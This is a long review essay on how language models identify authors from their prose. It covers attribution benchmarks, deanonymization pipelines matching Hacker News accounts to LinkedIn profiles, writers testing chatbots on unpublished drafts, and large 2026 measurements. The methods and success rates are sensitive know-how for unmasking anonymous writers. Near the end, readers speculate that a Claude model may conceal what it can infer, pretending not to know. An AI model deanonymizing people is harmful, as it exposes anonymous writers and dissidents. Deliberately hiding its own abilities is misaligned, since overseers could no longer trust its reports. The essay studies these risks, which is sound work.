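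The jump from 11 to 26 suggests that GPT-4 Turbo could recognise style but needed to be told which features to look at. In Latin, however, a list of features made most of the models tested less accurate. Schmidt and colleagues asked a specialist to list the features that scholars of Latin preaching rely on, and tested the list on authorship verification with 660 pairs of passages, half of them by the same author. The list lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 72% to 67%. Mistral's model also did slightly worse, and only Google's Gemini improved, by one point. GPT-4o did best, at 80%, with a brief instruction to pay attention to writing style. On the same pairs, LaBerta scored 69% and a classifier using character n-grams scored 58%.

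The models could find the features but drew the wrong conclusions from them. GPT-4o correctly noted that one sermon by Caesarius of Arles had long, balanced sentences and another had short questions and answers, but it concluded that two people had written them. A preacher can use both styles. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that misspellings and odd punctuation in a blog identify the author more directly than rhetorical devices in a sermon do. This seems right to me, but it may not explain the whole difference.

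In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-blogger test with three small open models, and their results cast further doubt on the list of features. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, attributed 13 of 30 texts correctly with each of three simpler prompts and 12 with the list. No prompt was consistently best across models and sets of bloggers, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. When a 100-token description of each blogger's style replaced the writing sample, the best score fell to 10, so a summary in words loses some of what the sample contains. A style embedding reached 17, but the researchers had tried several settings on the same 30 texts, so that score is probably too high.

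The models' explanations don't reliably show what helped either. Huang, Chen and Shu print two film reviews by the same person, a pair that GPT-4 judged correctly only when given the list of features. In its explanation, GPT-4 mentioned "occasional ellipses", but neither review has any. With a prompt about grammar, it answered wrongly and claimed that the second review contained no parentheses, although it contains two.

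### More candidates than a prompt can hold

A prompt can hold only a limited number of samples. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024), in *AIDBench*, drew on 24,095 machine-learning papers by 1,500 authors. They pooled the abstracts of papers by a few authors, took one out, and asked a model which of the rest shared an author with it. With 50 papers by five authors, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time. Random guessing would score 18%, and picking the abstract with the nearest embedding scored 46%. These are averages over only ten groups of authors, and the results varied widely between groups.

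For larger pools they added retrieval, in which an embedding model selects the texts most similar to the disputed one and the language model chooses among those. When retrieval cut 200 papers to 50, GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 40% of the time, and the Chinese model Kimi's was right 50% of the time. Picking the paper with the nearest embedding was right 10% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right only 2% of the time. Retrieval has a drawback for studying style because general-purpose embeddings mostly track meaning, so an author's paper on an unusual subject may be excluded before the language model chooses.

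Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, describe SALA, a system that combines conventional software with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to identify who wrote news articles. The software measures nine features of each article, including average sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and the share of words that occur only once. GPT-4.1 rates the tone and subjectivity and briefly summarises the style. It then receives all of these results for the disputed article and for each candidate, and judges how likely each candidate is to have written it.

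Each target author had 500 earlier articles on file. Half of the test articles were by the target authors and half by other people. Zhang and Zhang report F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's attributions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

| Target authors | SALA | GPT-4.1 reading without the counts | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
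| 1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

SALA's score fell to 0.36 with ten targets. It was 0.67 with one target but only ten earlier articles, barely above the 0.65 for reading without the counts. The lexical measurements alone, such as word length and vocabulary variety, scored 0.73 for one target.

The counts clearly helped GPT-4.1, but it is unclear how much the model itself contributed, because Zhang and Zhang did not train a conventional classifier on the same counts. Five hundred articles per author would have been ample for one. Some of the counts, such as the number of different words, also depend on an article's length, and an outlet's house style could affect others.

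Finding the candidates proved harder than comparing them. When the agent had to search the web for 20 possible authors, its list included the right one for 1.2% of articles, and the full system identified no authors correctly. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the list included the right author for 78% of articles, and SALA ranked that author first for 7.8% of articles.

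### Taking the topic away

Subject matter could have helped the models in every test so far. The simplest way to reduce its influence is to tell the model to ignore it. This instruction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 70% to 53% in Wen and colleagues' test with five authors, and GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 70% with the Latin pairs.

On the Latin texts, the instruction to disregard content made GPT-4o more reluctant to say that two passages shared an author. Its precision rose from 90% to 95%, while its recall fell from 63% to 43%. These figures suggest that the drops reflect something other than the contribution of topic. Schmidt and colleagues also measured how similar the passages were in meaning. For GPT-4o and Claude, the relation between that similarity and performance hardly changed when the prompt told them to disregard content. A model may not be able to ignore topic on request,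 so researchers have to control for it through their choice of texts.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on pairs of opinion articles from *The Guardian*, about 1,060 words long, by 13 writers on five topics. Every same-author pair covered two different topics, and every different-author pair shared one. A model that relies on topic will therefore do worse than chance, which makes this test harder than one that holds topic constant. On 200 pairs, half of each kind, GPT-4 Turbo had a precision of 74% and a recall of 51%, which works out at about 67% accuracy. The other four models had accuracies between roughly 48% and 55%. GPT-3.5 almost never said that two articles shared an author, and Baichuan2, a Chinese model, almost always did.

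One 2024 model could recognise a columnist across topics to a modest degree, and the others essentially could not. That model may not have relied on style alone, since a columnist may express the same politics in a book review and a piece on the economy. The test also did not include a classical method for comparison.

*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison, using a German fan-fiction site where the same people post stories, reviews and forum messages. When a pair of texts had the same author, the two came from different stories, reviews of different works or different discussion threads. This reduces the overlap in topic but does not remove it, because a fan may write several stories about the same characters.

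They tested Google's Gemma 4 in two ways. It averaged an F1 of 0.64 when prompted with the list of linguistic features and given no training for the task. This beat both classical methods, one of which used more than 4,000 features of style. But half of the pairs were by the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score higher, at 0.67.

Gemma did much better after training on labelled pairs and beat every other method, scoring 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum messages. When Kiefer and colleagues then set every text to 500 words and gave each method the same, smaller number of training pairs, Gemma lost its lead. A multilingual style embedding did best on reviews and stories, and the classical classifier did best on forum messages, though neither method's lead over Gemma was statistically significant. Much of Gemma's earlier advantage had come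 from having more training data.

A different kind of control supplies the content to the model so that mainly the style remains to be predicted. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, had a model paraphrase each text in a neutral style. They then showed a second model a candidate's text beside its neutral version, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured how well it predicted the original:

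score(candidate) = log P(disputed text | its neutral version, candidate's text, that text's neutral version).

The candidate with the highest average score across the available samples is the proposed author. All the candidates are scored on the same disputed text with the same paraphrase, so the text's general predictability does not affect their ranking. A sample on a similar subject could still help predict words that the paraphrase had lost.

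They tried this on English fan fiction from a 2018 competition designed to test attribution across fictional worlds. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right author 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the best specialised style embedding and 52% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. This is better evidence of sensitivity to style than any of the prompting results, and the method required no training on authorship. On a noisy collection of corporate emails, however, accuracy stayed between 21% and 24% regardless of model size.

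Short texts on one topic are harder still. PAN, a yearly competition in authorship analysis, includes a task of finding where one writer takes over from another in topic-controlled Reddit discussions. Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Call Claude* that language models with no training for the task beat the competition's suggested baselines at the level of single sentences. Those baselines were easy to beat, since for 2024 they were random guessing, always answering yes and always answering no. In a companion entry, *Team "better_call_claude"* (2025), a classifier trained on sentence pairs beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easy and hard versions of the task and fell just short of it on the medium one.

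### Matching people by their biographies

Someone who wants to unmask an anonymous account has no reason to control for topic. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They knew the right answers because these 987 people had linked to LinkedIn in their forum bios. Before the test, a language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The researchers then matched profiles to accounts in four steps.

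1. Extract: a language model summarises each user's comments, posts and bio as a biographical profile, and does the same for the jobs and schools on LinkedIn.
2. Search: an embedding model finds the 100 forum profiles closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
3. Reason: one language model picks the likeliest of the 100 or abstains, and a stronger one, GPT-5.2, checks the chosen pair.
4. Calibrate: GPT-5.2 states its confidence, and the system reports only matches above a threshold. Raising the threshold increases precision and lowers recall.

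| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search step alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At the stricter setting, the system correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes. When the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68% to 55%.

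The system relies mostly on biographical content, not style. Lermen and colleagues call semantic content their "primary signal", and the first step replaces people's own sentences with a model's summary, which discards most style cues. Their classical baseline also compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages rather than style, using a method adapted from one that matched anonymous film ratings to public ones. The gap between 0.1% and 45.1% therefore shows how much more biography a language model can extract from ordinary prose, but not whether it recognises style better than Delta.

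A second experiment used less biographical information. Lermen and colleagues split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a large film forum and several smaller ones, and kept only the films mentioned, with estimated ratings and comments. At 90% precision, recall was 8.5% overall, 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The forum figures probably overstate the danger to careful users, because people who link to their LinkedIn page have little interest in hiding their identity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of false matches should also apply to other users.

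### Telling writers apart without knowing them

In most of these experiments, a model can succeed using only the writing samples in the prompt, without having heard of any of the candidates. When Habib and colleagues removed the samples and left only anonymous labels for 15 bloggers, the best model scored 8%, where chance is 6.7%. A near-chance score was expected, since an anonymous label gives a model nothing to recall.

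Prior knowledge might still affect the results when the candidates are famous. GPT-4o could recognise two passages as Augustine's and match them for that reason. Schmidt and colleagues worried about this, but were somewhat reassured that accuracy fell as they added candidates, which they would not expect if the model were recalling memorised sermons. Their argument is reasonable but indirect, because partial recognition would also become less useful as the number of similar preachers grew.

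These results therefore show that models can distinguish between candidate writers, but they cannot establish that a model already knew any of them. They also do not settle the dispute between personas and correlations, since a model can compare two passages without a lasting representation of either author. But when the model has only a list of names, as with the reviewers in the ICML test, it has to rely on what it already knows about how those people write and what they write about.

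## Writers testing models on their own unpublished prose

Writers who paste an unpublished draft into a chatbot and ask who wrote it are testing open-world naming. Researchers and hobbyists call the ability to infer a writer's identity from a short text "truesight". Before mid-2026, most evidence for it came from such individual tests, which resemble medical case reports more than experiments.

### Two comments and a base model

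In early 2024 the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus tested GPT-4's base model on two new comments from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. One was by Gwern Branwen, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, and the other was by Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR. Janus gave the model each comment, followed by a new line reading "- comment by", and recorded its probabilities for the next token.

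| Next token | After Gwern's comment | After Barnes's comment |
|---|---|---|
| "gw" | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| "Beth" | 0.005% | 5.9% |

After Gwern's comment, another 7.5% went to "G", which also led to Gwern's name, for a total of about 92%. After Barnes's own comment, her name came fourth at 6%, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel".

The result for Barnes is more impressive than it looks, because she started from a much lower probability than Gwern. The odds of "Beth" were about 1,170 times higher after her own comment than after Gwern's, while the odds of "gw" were about 225 times higher after Gwern's comment than after hers. Gwern had posted more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong, and the one used here was about language models, a favourite subject. The prompt never mentioned LessWrong, but the names that received substantial probability all belonged to people who comment there, so the content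 had already narrowed the candidates.

Janus also tried davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff. It gave "gw" a probability of 1.3% after Gwern's comment and "Beth" 0.01% after Barnes's, but each writer's own comment still made that writer's name about four times as likely as the other writer's comment did. The weaker model had picked up some of the evidence, but the effect was too small to notice by reading its answers.

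Assistant models gave stranger answers. Gwern complained that ChatGPT-4 listed famous machine-learning researchers such as Ilya Sutskever, Daphne Koller and Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like Gwern. Gwern called this mode collapse, the tendency of post-trained models to give a narrow range of outputs. Arun Jose, another participant in the discussion, found that ChatGPT-4 named the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru for both comments. Anthropic's Claude did better. It named Gwern for Gwern's comment and suggested two of Barnes's colleagues for hers.

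The wording of the request seems to explain part of ChatGPT's failure. Another reader gave the public version of GPT-4 a fill-in-the-blank prompt like Janus's, and the model named Gwern in all ten tries. Post-training had not erased the association, but a direct question often failed to bring it out.

The same problem was still visible about two years later, when the blogger Dynomight asked ten assistant models who had written a post that was about to go online. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 were right. Five others said Scott Alexander, and the remaining three each named a different well-known blogger or podcaster. Dynomight then repeated the test, telling the models that the author was not Scott Alexander. Several named him anyway, and Kimi changed its correct answer to "A", so only Claude was right both times.

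A reader pasted the same post into the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, added "Author:", and got "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". Years earlier, Dynomight's blog had a subscription form with the name spelled roughly that way. Dynomight suggested that training on so many posts with the name at the end had made the model better at producing it. This fits the idea that models more readily name writers whose names come after their text, though the evidence is only one blog and a few samples.

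### Kelsey Piper's five texts

Piper had been giving unpublished drafts to new models, and Opus 4.7 was the first that identified her as the author every time. Her account in The Argument covers five kinds of text.

| Text | Approximate words | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | 125 | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | 145 | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
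| Film review | 300 | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel | 500 | Piper | K.J. Parker | not reported |
| College application essay | 230 | Piper | Piper | not reported |

The film review is probably the best evidence of the five. Piper had never published one, and this one praises *To Be or Not to Be*, a wartime comedy about a Polish acting troupe. A week earlier, the previous version, Opus 4.6, had firmly attributed it to the critic Elizabeth Sandifer. The other texts contain more clues to the author. Piper has written about education, and the progress report refers to itself as a blog post. The application essay, about 15 years old, describes competing in policy debate, and Piper concedes that the models could have reasoned from that fact. The essay also needed a more forceful prompt, because Claude was reluctant to identify a student applying to college.

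Piper then tried passages by friends who publish little or nothing under their own names. Claude identified none of them, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same circle of friends. For messages that one friend had written in a private Discord channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, both close friends of hers, one of them Piper. For more passages, it guessed other mutual friends, and it attributed a second friend's writing to yet another member of the circle.

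Piper attributes the model's mistakes to people picking up stylistic tics from their subculture. Justis Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, gives the model less credit, arguing that it recognises a niche and then names the niche's best-known writer. Piper would then get correct answers partly because she is that writer. Both explanations could be true, in which case the model would seem uncannily good to a group's most prominent member and useless to everyone else in it, although it was doing the same thing each time.

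### Replications

In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, describes trying three unpublished passages within days. The first, about 120 words long, described a child deciding to give up dairy. The second, about 55 words, introduced a planned post about family holidays, and the third, about 80 words, was an email about the direction of the fans at a dance. Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini each named him as the author of all three, so by then the ability was not unique to Claude.

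The 55-word passage contains no unusual facts. It says that Kaufman's mother's relatives spent a week together and that someone had asked how they organise it. One model's second guess was Kaufman's wife, Julia Wise, who writes about the same family. This suggests that subject matter contributed to the model's guesses even here.

Kaufman also reports the clearest case of models failing to identify a well-documented writer. He gave the same models four drafts of his college application essays from 2003, each between 332 and 602 words long, and they didn't name him for any of the drafts. He concludes that his style has drifted more than Piper's. The different results might also come from the content, since Piper's essay was about debating and explaining ideas in economics and politics, and she later made a career of explaining such ideas.

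Megan McArdle, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, shortened her texts to find out how many words Claude needed to identify her. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), it needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier and 1,132 words of a science fiction novel from just before the pandemic, but only 124 words for some passages of her eulogy for her mother. She had removed only the most specific biographical details from the eulogy, so it is unclear whether Claude needed fewer words because the eulogy sounded more like her columns or because it still contained facts about her life.

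In *Claude knows who you are*, the British blogger Patrick Stevens describes himself as one of the most minor personalities on the internet. He gave Claude Opus 4.7 two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu sweep, which he had typed in an incognito chat on 17 April 2026. He believes he had never written about the sport before the model's training ended, apart from perhaps three passing comments. The model reliably named him. Others who ran his prompt had very different success rates, and Stevens later said his own results had varied over time.

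### Olli Järviniemi's variations

Most of these writers changed only the text. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Olli Järviniemi also changed what the text revealed and counted the model's answers. He is a Finnish AI researcher who has a doctorate in number theory and posts on LessWrong.

His shortest prompt held two messages to friends, translated from Finnish. One mentioned "truesight-magia", and the other said that he had collected a list of about 20 Finns and asked Claude which of them had written a text. In 30 runs, Opus 4.7 named him 12 times, "Oliver Järviniemi" once, and Kaj Sotala, a better-known Finnish writer on LessWrong, 17 times. When he gave only the first message, in the original Finnish, it named Sotala in 23 of 30 runs. The model could have given these answers with almost no sensitivity to style, because very few Finns run truesight experiments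 and it mostly chose the most prominent of them.

Longer texts gave better evidence.

- A 500-word essay described building a bot for Goofspiel, a card game. Järviniemi worried that the game had given him away, because he had published code for it in January 2026, the month when the model's training data ended. He removed the paragraph about it, and Claude still named him six times out of six.
- A 500-word text discussed the philosophy of science and AI testing. He cut sentences from the end until the model stopped recognising him. Removing one sentence lowered the score from 6 of 12 to 0 of 12.
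- A 300-word proof of Pythagoras's theorem, in Finnish, led Claude to his name in five of six runs. He remained its top guess when he translated the proof into English.

The decisive sentence in the second text said that he was anxious about other people dismissing something "as non-Objective". Järviniemi takes the drop as a sign that Claude was using style as well as meaning. A drop from 6 to 0 would happen by chance only about once in 70 such comparisons, though he was looking for the point where the score collapsed, which makes a large drop easier to find. The sentence also expresses a particular attitude to evidence, so its content could explain the drop just as well.

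In a reply, Rauno Arike, an Estonian alignment researcher, isolated the effect of content more cleanly. He paired one fixed message about AI alignment with different messages that revealed his nationality. Given two of these pairs, Claude named another Estonian, Kaarel Hänni, in eight and seven runs out of ten. Given a pair that mentioned MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, it named Arike himself seven times. When Arike changed only Estonia to Finland in that pair, the answers split evenly between him and Järviniemi.

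### Writers whom the models missed

Mills has blogged under his own name for years, kept a Tumblr for more than a decade, and published short stories that drew hundreds of views. Claude could not identify him even from a recent post that he pasted in full, accidentally including the name of his blog. An academic replied that Opus 4.7 was hopeless at naming the author of his travel writing, although its training data included hundreds of pages of his technical work and he had told it his field. Stevens calls himself obscure too, so obscurity alone doesn't predict whom a model will fail to identify. The volume and kind of a person's public writing, and how often their name appears beside it, probably matter more.

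Stevens reported that Claude Opus 4.8 refused the task far more often than Opus 4.7 had, and that it never named him when it did guess, even with prompts as close as he could get to the ones that had worked before. Another LessWrong writer had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four turns before it would guess who wrote one essay, and its first 20 names did not include the right one. Opus 4.7 had named that writer at once from the same prompt. However, Opus 4.8 had earlier recognised the same person from 500 words of a forthcoming post with the most obvious clues removed.

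Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had trained the model to hide what it could infer, perhaps to protect dissidents and other anonymous writers. Such training would explain the refusals more easily than the wrong guesses, unless the model was also pretending not to know. These reports don't show whether the model was trained to conceal names or whether its behaviour was a side effect of other training. They add to the evidence from ChatGPT-4 that a model's failure to give a name is weak evidence that its weights lack the association. Fable 5.2's results on the ICML reviews show that the ability did not disappear from later models.

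### Vitalik Buterin's anonymous document

In the summer of 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, announced that at some point in the decade he had published a document of medium importance to Ethereum under another name. He challenged people to find it. He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important.

Someone found the document with the help of an AI, and Buterin confirmed the answer. He had written it in 2024 and disguised it by composing it in Chinese, translating it into English with the language model Qwen 2.5 on his own computer, and correcting the translation by hand. He said the AI had picked up on his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms, which the disguise had not changed.

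This task was easier than open-world naming. The searchers knew the author, could consult everything he had published, and knew roughly how large the pool was. Reaching even odds on one document out of 2,000 takes about 7.6 nats of evidence, compared with 11.5 for one author out of 100,000. It also helped that any number of people could enter and only one had to be right.

Recognising the author of a translated text comes close to the strict test of the persona account. Buterin's case fits that account, but his corrections may have restored some of his own English phrasing. A habitual way of setting out an algorithm is also a pattern in the text, which a model could associate with his name without representing how he thinks. His view of how the AI recognised him relies on the reasons it gave, which may not be the real ones.

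### What else could produce the right name

A chatbot may receive more than the text in the message box, including the user's name, saved preferences and notes from earlier conversations, and this can affect whom it names. One of Piper's readers tried to repeat her results but kept getting Scott Alexander, Matt Yglesias and others, then noticed that most of these names came from a list of writers in the account's preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

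Incognito mode is a partial check on such account leakage. Piper's test on a friend's computer is a better one, because nothing stored in Piper's account could reach it. Piper also got the same result through the API, which programmers use to send text to a model without the chat application. Järviniemi ran all his tests with no system prompt and no memory files. Kaufman describes no comparable precautions, but his old essays serve as an unplanned check, because if his account had been leaking his name, the models should have been able to use it for those as well.

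The text may also have been in the training data. Using unpublished writing mostly rules this out, but Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers used a section of his 2019 book in his replication. Claude may have memorised that section, so his replication is much weaker evidence than the others.

Topic is harder to rule out as an explanation, and in several cases it was plainly enough to identify the writer. When Claude Opus recognised an unsigned text by Ben Werdmuller, who works on technology at the news organisation ProPublica, it cited decentralised social networks, the demographics of newsrooms and the early web. Werdmuller notes in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* that he writes about these subjects regularly. Mark Carrigan describes in *Ask an LLM* how he gave Opus 4.5 a page of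 an academic draft, and the first clue it listed was a citation of the sociologist Margaret Archer. Stevens's jiu-jitsu passage and Piper's film review are the best evidence here against recognition by topic alone, because neither writer was known for the subject. Järviniemi redacted only the most obvious topic from his essay, and the rest still discussed cognitive biases and working with Claude.

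Another reader of Piper's proposed that Claude had learned that she tests models this way. Few people ask chatbots to guess authors, and she had been doing it with each new model, so a request to name the author of a vaguely Piper-like passage might suggest her before the style did. Using a friend's computer or the API does not rule this out, because the request itself would be the clue. The prompt for her film review even described it as one of a series of tests.

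This objection applies more strongly to Stevens's prompt, because it told Claude that it had consistently identified him before from his published writing. That excludes nearly everyone who has never published. If a prompt narrows the field from 100,000 people to 1,000, the text needs to supply 4.6 fewer nats of evidence, which is about what 90 tokens of prose provide at the rate in the earlier example. Stevens checked that the framing alone did not produce his name, so the prompt was not sufficient by itself, but it could still have contributed a lot.

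A better check is to keep the request the same and change the text. Kaufman did this with his 2003 essays. If the model had been naming people because they were likely to try such a test, it should have named him again. He was a likely person to try one, since he had written in 2023 about using stylometry to unmask users of another forum. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 his usual request with one bland sentence about a conversation with his mother. When the model agreed to guess, its most common answer was Scott Alexander. The request therefore seems to push the model towards writers in and around the LessWrong community, but not towards Järviniemi in particular. The test with Piper's friends counts somewhat against her result, because the model named her as the author of someone else's words.

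None of these checks corrects for selective reporting. Writers are more likely to publish a result when Claude names them than when it fails to. Gwern's collection of links on the subject, the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, lists five posts about Opus 4.7 recognising particular writers, but omits Mills's post and Stevens's report on Opus 4.8. A LessWrong user who tried eight texts got four correct identifications, and thought they owed more to content than to style. Careful counts don't correct for selective reporting either, because Järviniemi's 12 correct answers in 30 runs measure how consistently the model responded to one prompt, not how many writers it would recognise.

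A few well-controlled cases are enough, though, to show that Opus 4.7 could name some writers from a few hundred words it had never seen, on subjects they had not written about before, with no access to their accounts. Volunteers can't show how often it could do so for an ordinary published writer, because they choose both the texts and which results to report.

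## Naming authors without candidates: the large measurements of 2026

To find out how often a model can name an ordinary published writer, researchers have to choose the texts before they see the answers and count every failure. Hardly anyone had done this without giving the model a list of candidates before late 2026, and the early results were poor.

### Famous novels and false names

In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2024) split the ten most popular books on Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright works, into 400-word passages. They asked three open models who had written each passage and checked a sample of the answers by hand. Mixtral 8x7B was right 74% of the time, Llama 2 13B 42% and Gemma 7B 32%. The models had almost certainly trained on all ten books, and many passages must have contained the characters' names,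 so a correct answer needed little sensitivity to style.

Mixtral named Jane Austen and Charles Dickens correctly every time. For three novels by Tobias Smollett, an eighteenth-century Scottish writer, its accuracy was between 10% and 29%, and it usually gave a wrong name instead of admitting ignorance. To measure this, Adewumi and colleagues proposed a Simple Hallucination Index:

SHI = o/(o + u) · (1 − c/t),

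where *c* is the number of correct names, *o* the number of wrong ones, *u* the number of passages without a usable answer, and *t* the total. Since *t* = *c* + *o* + *u*, the formula simplifies to *o*/*t*, the share of passages that received a wrong name. For Smollett's *Roderick Random*, that was 141 of 162 passages, or 87%.

The failure rate for Smollett is odd, because people had downloaded each of his three books about twice as often as *Great Expectations*. Downloads from one website are evidently a poor guide to how well a model knows an author. The study is also a poor guide to what the best models of its time could do, because it tested only three small models. GPT-4's base model could already recognise Gwern from a single new comment.

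### 18,677 texts

The main evidence on open-world naming comes from Desai and colleagues, who collected six sets of texts and asked several leading models to name each text's author.

They prompted the model to name the human author of the text as precisely as possible, and to give its best answer even when unsure. The model first listed its observations, each with a quotation, the author it pointed to, and how strongly it pointed to that author. It then weighed the observations, picked out the decisive factors, and gave a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. For Reddit comments, it had to give the exact username.

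The researchers sent nearly all of these requests through an API to keep account details out of the prompt. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written.

| Set | Texts | Why the model should not have memorised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 peer reviews | 15,136 | Neither the reviews nor their authorship became public |
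| Contributed peer reviews, 2015–2026 | 398 | Authorship never became public; the text of 19 did |
| Public peer reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | Published after 22 September 2026 |
| Papers in computational linguistics | 120 | Posted 19–22 October 2026 |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | Posted 23 September–23 October 2026 |
| Reddit comments of at least 200 words | 1,258 | Posted after 22 September 2026 |

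The ICML reviews come from 3,342 reviewers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a programme co-chair of the conference and had ethics approval to analyse the reviews. He ran every experiment on them himself, so his co-authors never saw them. The 398 contributed reviews come from four of the study's authors and two doctoral students.

The date in the table is the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Desai and colleagues used a release date because a model's stated knowledge cutoff generally covers only pretraining, and post-training may add later text. Opus 5.5 therefore can't have seen any of the recent texts. Claude Fable 5.2 has a stated cutoff of June 2026, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, after the researchers had finished collecting the texts. Its scores on the recent sets, unlike its scores on the private reviews, therefore rely on the assumption that its post-training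 did not include those texts.

### How often the models were right

| Set | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Contributed reviews | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Papers (any co-author) | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
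| Public reviews | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

Fable 5.2 and DeepSeek ran at high reasoning effort and the other models at medium, so the table does not rank them quite fairly. A paper counted as correct if the model named any co-author. An ICML review counted as correct if the model gave the reviewer's name, ignoring differences in initials and middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 scored 50% on the ICML reviews.

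Scores on public reviews were low because many of the reviews were AI-generated. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, labelled about half of them that way, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of those. It named the reviewer for 39% of the rest, and for 78% of the 90 reviews from the Nature group of journals. A reviewer who lets a chatbot write the review removes most of their own style from it, but may also contribute fewer of their own opinions, so this difference does not show whether the model needs the reviewer's style or their opinions.

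The contributed reviews come from only six people, so although they look like the closest match to the ICML result, a model's average on them depends heavily on which of the six it can recognise. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior writers and 23% of those by the other four. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on this set was less than half its score on the ICML reviews.

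On Reddit, accuracy per comment overstates how many people are at risk, because the most active users are the easiest to name and also wrote more of the comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Its accuracy ranged from 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have favoured programming forums when choosing training data.

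### What a review gives away

The ICML result is the strongest in the study, but ICML reviewers are an unusually easy population to search. A model that recognises a text as a machine-learning review has a few thousand plausible authors to consider instead of millions. Reaching even odds on one of 3,342 equally likely reviewers takes about 8.1 nats of evidence. If the reviewed paper's subject narrows the field to 50 specialists, 3.9 nats are enough. Järviniemi saw the same effect on a smaller scale, when Opus 4.7 named one of three LessWrong users from Finland and Estonia in the vast majority of its guesses.

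Reviewers also write about their own field, and often about themselves. In a signed review for *Nature Sustainability*, Caspar Kaiser described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and disputed the paper's interpretation of the long-run relation between income and wellbeing. Fable 5.2 named him and listed the decisive clues as his description of himself, his specialist reading of that relation, and British spelling combined with slightly non-native syntax. According to its explanation, the subject narrowed the candidates to a few specialists and the style eliminated most of those. Citations can make the task easier still. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work, compared with 17% of the others. Knowing the subject is far from enough, since Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review.

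The 55% shows that the model can recognise authors across genres, but it doesn't measure how well the model recognises style. Few researchers sign their reviews, so the model probably learned about these people from their papers, talks and posts, then recognised them in a kind of writing it had rarely, if ever, seen under their names. Either a picture of each person or a large store of associations between names, methods and favourite objections would explain this.

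The Reddit result is less impressive in this respect. The most recognisable users had written hundreds of posts in the same forum over the previous year, so the model could match a new comment to old ones in the same genre and on the same subjects. Naming the username behind a public comment also exposes nobody, because the comment already shows it. The danger is that a model could link that username to what the same person writes elsewhere under another name, which Desai and colleagues did not test.

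### Length, repetition and confidence

Every model did better on longer texts. Fable 5.2 named the author for 4 of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000. Both groups are small, and established authors may be more likely to publish long pieces, so length may not explain the whole difference.

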